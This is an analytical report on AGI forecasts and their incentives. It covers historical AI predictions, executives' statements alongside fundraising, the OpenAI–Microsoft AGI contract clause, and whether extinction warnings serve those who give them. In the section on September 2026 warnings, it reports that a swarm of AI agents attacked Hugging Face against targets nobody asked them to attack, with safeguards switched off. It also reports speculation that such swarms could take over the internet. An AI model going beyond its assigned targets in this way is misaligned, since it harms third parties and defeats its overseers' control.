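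Overpromising probably made AI easier to attack. Researchers had presented narrow successes as steps toward general intelligence, so a critic who refuted that connection could question the whole field. The cuts to machine translation funding best fit the usual story that overpromising led to lost support, because a committee compared what researchers had hoped for with what their programs could do. Other reasons were enough to explain the British and American cuts of 1973.

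The most prominent optimists suffered little for their errors. Newell and Simon won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, eight years after the chess deadline had passed. The award recognised their research, but the failed prediction evidently didn't disqualify them. Michie's laboratory, by contrast, lost support, even though he had reported the 1972 survey in which many respondents expected a wait of more than 50 years.

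### The boom of the 1980s

In the 1980s researchers sold a narrower kind of program called an expert system, which applied rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing blood infections. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders and said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, covers Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's and the leading promoter of expert systems. After Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, Feigenbaum warned that only massive public investment could stop Japan from overtaking the United States. He also co-founded three companies, so his warning served his interests. But he has continued to insist, long after the expert systems market collapsed, that a few hundred well-chosen rules can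 match a skilled professional, which suggests he believed his own claims.

DARPA, formerly ARPA, promised Congress direct military uses for AI and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. At a conference in 1984, while the field was still well funded, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicle failed, Japan abandoned its computing program, start-ups collapsed and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. Researchers were already calling this an "AI winter". DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, and much of the rest of McDermott's worst case also happened.

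Exaggeration contributed to the bust, but so did costs that buyers hadn't expected. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this. Federal budget cuts also reduced DARPA's spending.

McDermott wanted researchers to discipline themselves, but each had a reason to leave that to others. A person who exaggerates may win a grant or a customer, while the whole field shares the later loss of trust.

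Researchers had become more careful, at least about human-level AI. In the main collection of forecasts on the subject, Muehlhauser counted only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, though he thinks a wider search would find more. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that human-level AI would require conceptual breakthroughs and take "five to 500 years". Such a wide range may have been an honest statement of ignorance, and it also protected him from the embarrassment Simon had suffered.

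### Ninety-five predictions

Researchers later assembled enough old forecasts to look for signs of self-interest. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and collected 257 AI predictions made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that included a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance.

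Many people suspect that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to refute them during their careers. In a test of this suspicion, 34 of 95 predictions, more than a third, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed the law after hearing that Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, had compared predictions of when human minds would be uploaded into computers with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched, but nobody kept her data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected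 death.

If the law held, a 30-year-old would tend to put AI about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection, the correlation is −0.017, which is close to zero. This is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but it doesn't show whether money or professional standing affects forecasts. Hope of escaping death may also matter more in predictions of mind uploading, which could save the forecaster directly.

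Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups.

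Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Of the researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 percent had predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers. The samples are tiny, though, and the 54 percent represents only seven people.

Another of the original arguments fails. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 forecasts already proved wrong had a similar spread of waiting times to the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasts probably shared their flaws. But a forecast made in 1995 for 2045 could not have failed by 2012, so any list of failures will contain mostly short forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this bias and offers a more direct comparison. All six forecasts from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen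 by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Forecasts from before and after 2000 looked similar.

A forecaster can keep predicting that AGI is 20 years away without being evasive. Suppose she believes that AGI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough with a 3.4 percent chance of happening in any year. Her median date is then 20 years away. If ten years pass without the breakthrough and she learns nothing else, her median date will still be 20 years away.

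AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, which left 65 forecasts in the corrected collection. The sample is still narrow. Muehlhauser found that 18 of the forecasts came from one close-knit group of futurists and 23 from a single series of interviews, and people from the same circles had organised the search.

### What long-range forecasts assume

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that long-range forecasts mislead policymakers because they look like technical findings but depend on beliefs about history. Predicting that AGI will transform society requires assuming that machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that past trends are a guide to the distant future, and that innovation will overcome obstacles. Knowing how current systems work doesn't settle whether these assumptions are true. Yet in 2023 the UN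 secretary-general, António Guterres, cited a warning signed by AI experts as though the experts agreed, when they were deeply divided.

Theodore Modis, a sceptic who argues that growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States, use has passed 90 percent. The early part of an S-curve looks much like unlimited growth, so the data alone may not show where growth will level off.

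Fisher and Severini also worry that belief in AGI reinforces itself, because governments and companies that think it inevitable will race to build it first and may bring it about by racing. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan show how such a race can start, since American, British and European programmes all followed Japan's. A race isn't enough, though, because none of these programmes produced general intelligence.

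Forecasters today can reply that they have better evidence than Simon did. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that some inputs to forecasts have predictive value. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its measured performance. Sarma and colleagues also count large investments as informed bets, although investors put billions of dollars into AI in the 1980s too.

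Measured trends alone don't make a forecast reliable. The three forecasts that Muehlhauser found from 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated computing power to the level the forecasters attributed to the human brain. They had to guess what programs would do with that power, while researchers can now use scaling laws to measure part of the answer. Forecasters still need judgement to turn a model's test results into a date for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check that judgement against. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates, including early ones.

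## Do executives gain by saying that AGI is near?

The heads of today's AI companies need investors, chip suppliers, engineers, customers and governments to believe in their work, whereas early AI researchers needed to convince only a few military agencies. Predicting that AGI is near can appeal to all of these newer audiences. Many records show executives using such predictions to seek support, but far fewer show that the predictions persuaded anyone.

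### Raising money and building data centres

Investors care about the date because money earned sooner is worth more. Suppose AGI would bring a company profits worth $1 trillion on the day it arrived. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year should value those profits at about $400 billion today if AGI is five years away, but at only about $65 billion if it is fifteen years away. An executive who persuades the investor to expect AGI in five years instead of fifteen makes those profits look about six times as valuable today.

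Data centres add to the pressure because companies pay for them long before earning any revenue from them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026) that the company spends money on land, power and chips 18 to 24 months before it can charge for them. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had taken on more than $1 trillion in obligations for data centres and chips while still making a loss. Some investors worried that the deals were circular, since suppliers were funding OpenAI, which was supposed to pay them.

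Altman has used AGI to explain this spending. When asked what unified the deals in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he began his answer with "we're trying to build very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". In a 2025 blog post, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear plants, AI might work out how to cure cancer. But when he answered doubters directly, he talked about sales. "Revenue is growing steeply," he said in the autumn of 2025, and in February 2026 he told CNBC that the deals would be circular if new revenue didn't arrive.

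The table lists some of Altman's statements alongside OpenAI's fundraising. Fortune (2025) reported the January 2025 statement. The July 2026 remark, in which he uses a word for runaway technological change, comes from a podcast covered in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026). The August remark comes from another podcast, covered in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

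| Date | Altman's statement | OpenAI's finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Raising $6 billion to $6.5 billion |
| 20 January 2025 | OpenAI has not built AGI, and fans should cut their expectations "100x" | One day before the launch of Stargate |
| 27 February 2026 | AGI is a "near term thing", but he gives no date | Announcing $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
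| July 2026 | "We are now in the singularity" | One month after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public |
| August 2026 | "We've all been too ambitious on timelines" | Still preparing the share sale |

Altman's second and fifth statements lowered expectations, and they came at times as sensitive as the other three. A list that left them out could make it look as if he talks up AGI whenever he needs money.

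A list of bold statements alone would prove little. If a company spends nine months of every year preparing, seeking or closing funding deals, and its chief executive makes three bold predictions at random times, there is a 42 percent chance (0.75³) that all three will fall in those months. A technical advance could also prompt both a bold prediction and a funding round, without either causing the other. A fair test would count all of an executive's statements, including cautious ones, and compare fundraising months with quiet months, of which OpenAI has had few.

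### Recruits and customers

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has openly linked AGI to recruitment. When he announced in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence, he told The Verge that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. He gave no date, and Hanna and Bender note that he admitted in the same interview to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. He was offering recruits an ambitious goal, which doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

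Talk of AGI also motivates current employees. According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" The chants may have raised morale, but they are some evidence of sincerity, since they weren't directed at investors or customers.

OpenAI has also used the term AGI in selling. Its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". Fried reported that Brockman closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". The model cost more to use than many of its competitors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI defines AGI by such work, so GDPval was the most relevant result it could have published. The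 omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but customers had to judge the claim without that result.

A customer who fears falling behind will buy sooner, and that fear doesn't depend on the word AGI. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, said that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. That claim would be very useful for selling AI, but when the podcaster David Senra put it to Altman that August, Altman disagreed and said that people keep buying from the same companies out of habit.

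### The race with China

Executives also use the prospect of AGI to ask governments for favourable rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites OpenAI's argument that certain regulations, including rules on using copyrighted material, would damage America's chances in the AGI race against China. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, so they would save a lot of money if they didn't have to pay for copyrighted works.

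The case for racing rests on four assumptions, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- A rival is racing or is likely to start.

A company head who predicts AGI within three years supplies the first assumption in the argument for racing to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the rest of the argument as a game between two countries. Each scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. A country therefore scores higher by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), and a government that accepts these scores will resist any rule that slows its own companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the scores because they think a race makes catastrophe more likely for the winner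 as well.

Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed by 99 votes to 1. They don't show that legislators voted for the ban because they expected AGI.

A prediction that AGI is near can equally support stricter rules, since governments would have less time to prepare. Amodei gives some of the earliest dates in the industry and has argued for a larger government role in AI. Executives who want lighter regulation therefore need to persuade officials both that AGI is near and that China is close behind.

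### A contract that put a price on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose rights to technology developed afterwards if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

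The $100 billion profit test came from a 2023 agreement, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate that sum, the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors. The reported threshold protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could cut it off only after building systems capable of earning that much. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted, so it couldn't plausibly declare AGI soon. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 had set a similar target, $92 billion, for its return on an investment of about $13 billion.

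The wording still left room for a dispute, because a system can be "able" to generate $100 billion before it has earned anything. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* described the companies' 2025 negotiations over the clause as acrimonious. Microsoft pushed to remove the clause and reportedly considered walking away from the deal. Goldman also cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. That is unusually direct evidence of a contract influencing what a company might publish about AGI.

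OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, but Microsoft (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrives sooner. If the panel agreed that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive right to host the interface through which software developers use OpenAI's models, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end after 2030 in any case.

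Microsoft also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which would have offset part of its loss from an AGI verdict. If the verdict cancelled $100 of payments to Microsoft, OpenAI would keep the $100 and Microsoft's stake would gain roughly $27, leaving Microsoft about $73 worse off. An early declaration of AGI by OpenAI would also have freed Microsoft sooner from limits on the computing power it could use to build AGI itself with OpenAI's technology.

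In April 2026 the companies dropped the arrangement. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's rights to the models are no longer exclusive. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

| Period | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one |
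|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | Access to OpenAI's later technology | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Revenue share, exclusive hosting, research methods | OpenAI, mostly | Microsoft, mostly |
| Since April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Neither, under the contract | Neither, under the contract |

OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI while it would have gained from doing so, though the profit threshold and later the panel were obstacles. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months after the clause ended. When one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted by Siegler. A year earlier, the same remark might have started a legal fight over billions of dollars. The new contract made the claim less legally risky, but Astra was also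 a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had released a year earlier, so there are two possible explanations for the timing.

A newer contract may also tie a payment to AGI. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion later. According to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, The Information reported during the negotiations that the second payment might depend on an AGI milestone or a public share sale, but Reuters couldn't verify the report. The signed agreement does include a share sale as a trigger, along with a second milestone that is blacked out in the public filings.

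Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached". This leaves open a deal that pays out when AGI is reached, although GeekWire took him to have ruled out AGI as the hidden milestone. If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI would have a $35 billion incentive to announce AGI before the commitment expires at the end of 2028.

### How promises attract resources

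Sociologists were studying promises about technology long before ChatGPT. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, argued in 1993 that a promise can turn into an obligation. An engineer promises that a technology will be possible, and a funder finds the promise plausible enough to pay for a research programme. Other laboratories join to avoid missing out. By then the engineer has to deliver, because budgets and careers depend on it. In a 2006 overview of this field, the sociology of expectations, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente described expectations as generative, in that they attract interest and investment, make a line of work seem legitimate, and give strangers a shared idea of what to prepare for.

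Nothing in this account requires the promise to be false. A bridge also begins as a promise that attracts money.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI and reaches a harsher conclusion. In ordinary hype, people promise a product soon, and the hype fades if the product disappoints. In what he calls "deep hype", they promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check the promise now. He describes a loop in which people respond to uncertainty about AGI's meaning, use, date and value with scenarios, prototypes and technical documents that make a nonexistent machine seem concrete. Venture capitalists, who look for unprofitable companies with a small chance of enormous growth, then invest, which makes the story more believable. The investment also raises new questions about jobs, war and human survival,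 which lead to more stories.

Vague promises also survive disappointment better. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin, which struggle to recover if they fail at their one purpose. A prediction of "AGI by the end of 2025" would have been proved wrong on 1 January 2026, but there is no date by which "AGI will transform civilisation" must come true. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made an intermediate promise, with a precise deadline but no test. The Decoder reported that they aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when the time comes.

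Belsunces Gonçalves calls his paper theoretical, and its evidence is a series of statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. These can show that executives make open-ended promises, but not how often, or whether investors would have paid less without them, because he doesn't compare companies that promised AGI with companies that didn't. He also assumes that the promises are inflated, which is the point in dispute. He describes AGI's champions as people who reject democratic regulation of technology, which is a poor description of Amodei.

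### Missed dates, early believers and careful investors

Executives who promise too much may lose credibility. Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it a modest improvement, and Goldman reported growing signs that talk of AGI had raised hopes the technology couldn't meet. Amodei has since written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, his own included, is that they haven't yet delivered on their promises. But the penalty seems to have been light. Six months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion. Investors may have overlooked the disappointment because revenue was growing, or they may never have relied on the predicted dates.

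Many founders also believed in AGI before it could make them rich. Shane Legg helped popularise the term in the early 2000s, years before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015, when it was a research organisation with no products. This is good evidence that they sincerely thought AGI was possible and worth pursuing. It is weaker evidence that their timelines are sincere, since a person can believe in AGI for twenty years and still give investors a shorter forecast. Investors may also have chosen to fund the most optimistic founders, which would make public forecasts earlier even if nobody lied.

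Large investors don't have to take an executive's word. Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion but held back 70 percent of it, with conditions and an expiry date. When Jassy explained the investment on CNBC, he never mentioned AGI. He talked about demand and about Amazon's Trainium chips, which he said gave OpenAI 30 to 40 percent more performance for its money. But Amazon is also a supplier to OpenAI, which agreed on the day of Amazon's promise to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years. Amazon's willingness to invest is therefore weak evidence of when, or whether, it expects AGI.

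### Executives who play AGI down

Several executives have dampened expectations about AGI, which suggests that predicting an early date is not always good for business. Altman's "100x" post of January 2025 answered rumours, fed by his own employees' teasers, that OpenAI had already built AGI. The next day, at the Stargate launch, Masayoshi Son predicted that AGI would come "very, very soon". Altman may simply have been telling the truth. His post may also have kept people from expecting too much of OpenAI's next products, and the company had good reason to deny the rumour because its main contract depended on whether it had achieved AGI.

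In the summer of 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and now a technology investor, said in April that AGI was three to five years away, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation and that it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". Tegmark gave no evidence of what Altman was saying in private. Hanna and Bender, by contrast, see the promise of AGI as a way to hold off regulation. If a wish to avoid regulation can explain both promoting AGI and playing it down, neither is evidence of that wish.

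Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had a clearer financial interest. In February 2025 he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". At the time, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology. His objection is reasonable even so, because a company that judges its own progress can choose an easy test. Eight months later, the two companies agreed that an outside panel would verify any such declaration.

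When Altman said in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", he was talking about how quickly businesses change, not when AGI will arrive. He had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4's release in 2023, and he blamed the delay on habit and on the industry's failure to design the right product. In the same interview he said that the smartest models were roughly as smart as the smartest people and would soon overtake them. A chief executive preparing to sell shares may be glad to lower expectations of quick disruption without lowering expectations for the technology.

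## Do warnings of catastrophe serve those who give them?

Critics think AI executives gain from warning about their technology as well as from promoting it. Some argue that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Others argue that warnings frighten governments into writing rules that keep out competitors, or that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. A warning could bring any of these benefits even if it were true and the speaker believed it.

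### Five days in September 2026

A wave of warnings in September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI. As he left, he wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He added that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

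Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, though he said the company was "trying its best". His forecast runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030 and includes no probability.

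The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* dates Hubinger's warning to Tuesday 8 September, while other outlets date Coxon's post to the 9th. Stanciuc's article about them appeared at 12:33 a.m. on the 9th in California, so both men probably posted on the evening of the 8th, California time.

Better-known people soon joined in. The table draws on *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball; *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026); and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), which gives the times of the 12 September statements.

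| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and former Google researcher | Hubinger's estimate is "not unreasonable" |
| By 10 September | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | There is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon |
| 12 September, 10 a.m. in New York | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" |
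| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", but the details need work |

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen. He was also asking for less than a pause, since companies would keep training models but take more time to make them safe.

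### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, "intentional or not". AI is extraordinarily expensive, and the spending pays off only if people use it throughout their lives. Serazio argues that if a technology seems able to wipe out civilisation, it must also seem able to handle office email. The warnings also give companies an answer when investors ask what all the capital is buying. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

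Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", which is plausible, since he told the public that his employers were reckless. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

There is less evidence that danger appeals to customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to prefer reassurance in their advertisements.

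Anthropic's share offering provides limited evidence of how investors react to such warnings. The Information reported that Hubinger's warning was "potentially complicating" the sale. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry doesn't show how much Anthropic expected to lose.

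On 19 November, ten weeks after the resignation, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was the largest initial public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but that doesn't mean they helped it. They could have reduced the proceeds by a tenth, from $90 billion, or increased them by a tenth, from about $74 billion, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have raised without them. Investors may have taken the danger as proof that the technology was powerful, ignored it, or worried about it and bought anyway because they expected high profits.

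By contrast, Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay disappointed people hoping for a share sale, so it is hard to explain his safety concerns as simply a sales pitch. But OpenAI may still have been seeking new money. Four days later, The Express Tribune ran the headline "OpenAI eyes $1.2 trillion funding round".

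### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Fixed costs are one way a company can benefit from such rules. If a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a start-up with sales of $100 million spends half. The larger company may welcome the law even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

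In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. That month Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science council, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

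Amodei's September plan gives this charge something to work with. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

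Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Limits on the most advanced models would have little effect on a start-up training small ones, but they might keep a newcomer from catching up with Anthropic and the other leaders.

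An executive who sincerely feared a race would also ask for joint limits, because a company that slows down alone lets its rivals take the lead and may not make anyone safer. The request therefore doesn't show whether an executive is afraid or seeking an advantage. Whether particular rules favour the leading companies depends on whom the rules exempt and how much they cost to follow.

Late on 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the call for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is too harsh, because a sincere company might also refuse to slow down alone. Both companies have taken partial steps. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.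 Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could let outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

The accusers have stakes as well. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away when he made his accusation, so strict rules on open models would have hurt the company. Ng backs AI start-ups. Sacks invests in technology and advises President Trump, who wants AI to drive growth and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

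A simple theory of capture also doesn't easily explain why AI companies lobby against regulation. OpenAI has opposed rules that it said would hold America back against China. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company might support a weak law to head off a strict one, so its opposition to some bills doesn't refute the charge of capture. Settling the question would require examining a particular bill and working out who would have borne its costs.

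### Attention taken from present harms

Other critics worry less about the laws the companies want than about the problems the warnings draw attention away from. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that discussion had returned to existential risk at the expense of present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) lists fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy. It cites the view of Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, that existential claims may create a smokescreen, intentionally or not.

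A forum post called *AGI Hype* turns the worry into a comparison of outcomes.

| | Lawmakers write rules for today's AI | Lawmakers write rules for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on the industry unclear | Effect on the industry unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Rules limit the industry's power | Companies profit from ordinary AI with few constraints |

On these assumptions, a company does better when lawmakers concentrate on AGI, because that focus helps it in the one case where the effect is clear. The comparison depends on rules for AGI leaving present products alone, but outside evaluators with access to a company's training methods could catch problems in both AGI and present products. A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that the right policy depends on whether AGI is near, not on who profits from saying so. The post's author replied that lawmakers should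 weigh research from across the field instead of relying on the companies' word.

Journalists widely described the agents in the Hugging Face attack as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. OpenAI gains if people talk about rogue agents instead of its own poor security. Yet Amodei used the attack to argue for outside checks on companies, which is also a sensible response to poor security.

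Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical, and he believes Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. He complains that interviewers don't question them hard enough. When Coxon was asked on CNN how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. People who study fraud or copyright compete for attention and funding with those who warn of extinction, so they have their own reason to want talk of extinction dropped.

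### Fears older than the companies

The fear that AI could cause extinction predates OpenAI and Anthropic, so they didn't invent it to sell their products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, about five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Companies can still amplify an old fear when it is useful to them, and Ball argues that the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

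Some people have also left jobs to warn the public. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon left his job at Anthropic. Someone who quits has less reason to promote a former employer's products, but a dramatic resignation can bring publicity. Within weeks of leaving, Coxon, a junior researcher, had appeared on CNN and PBS.

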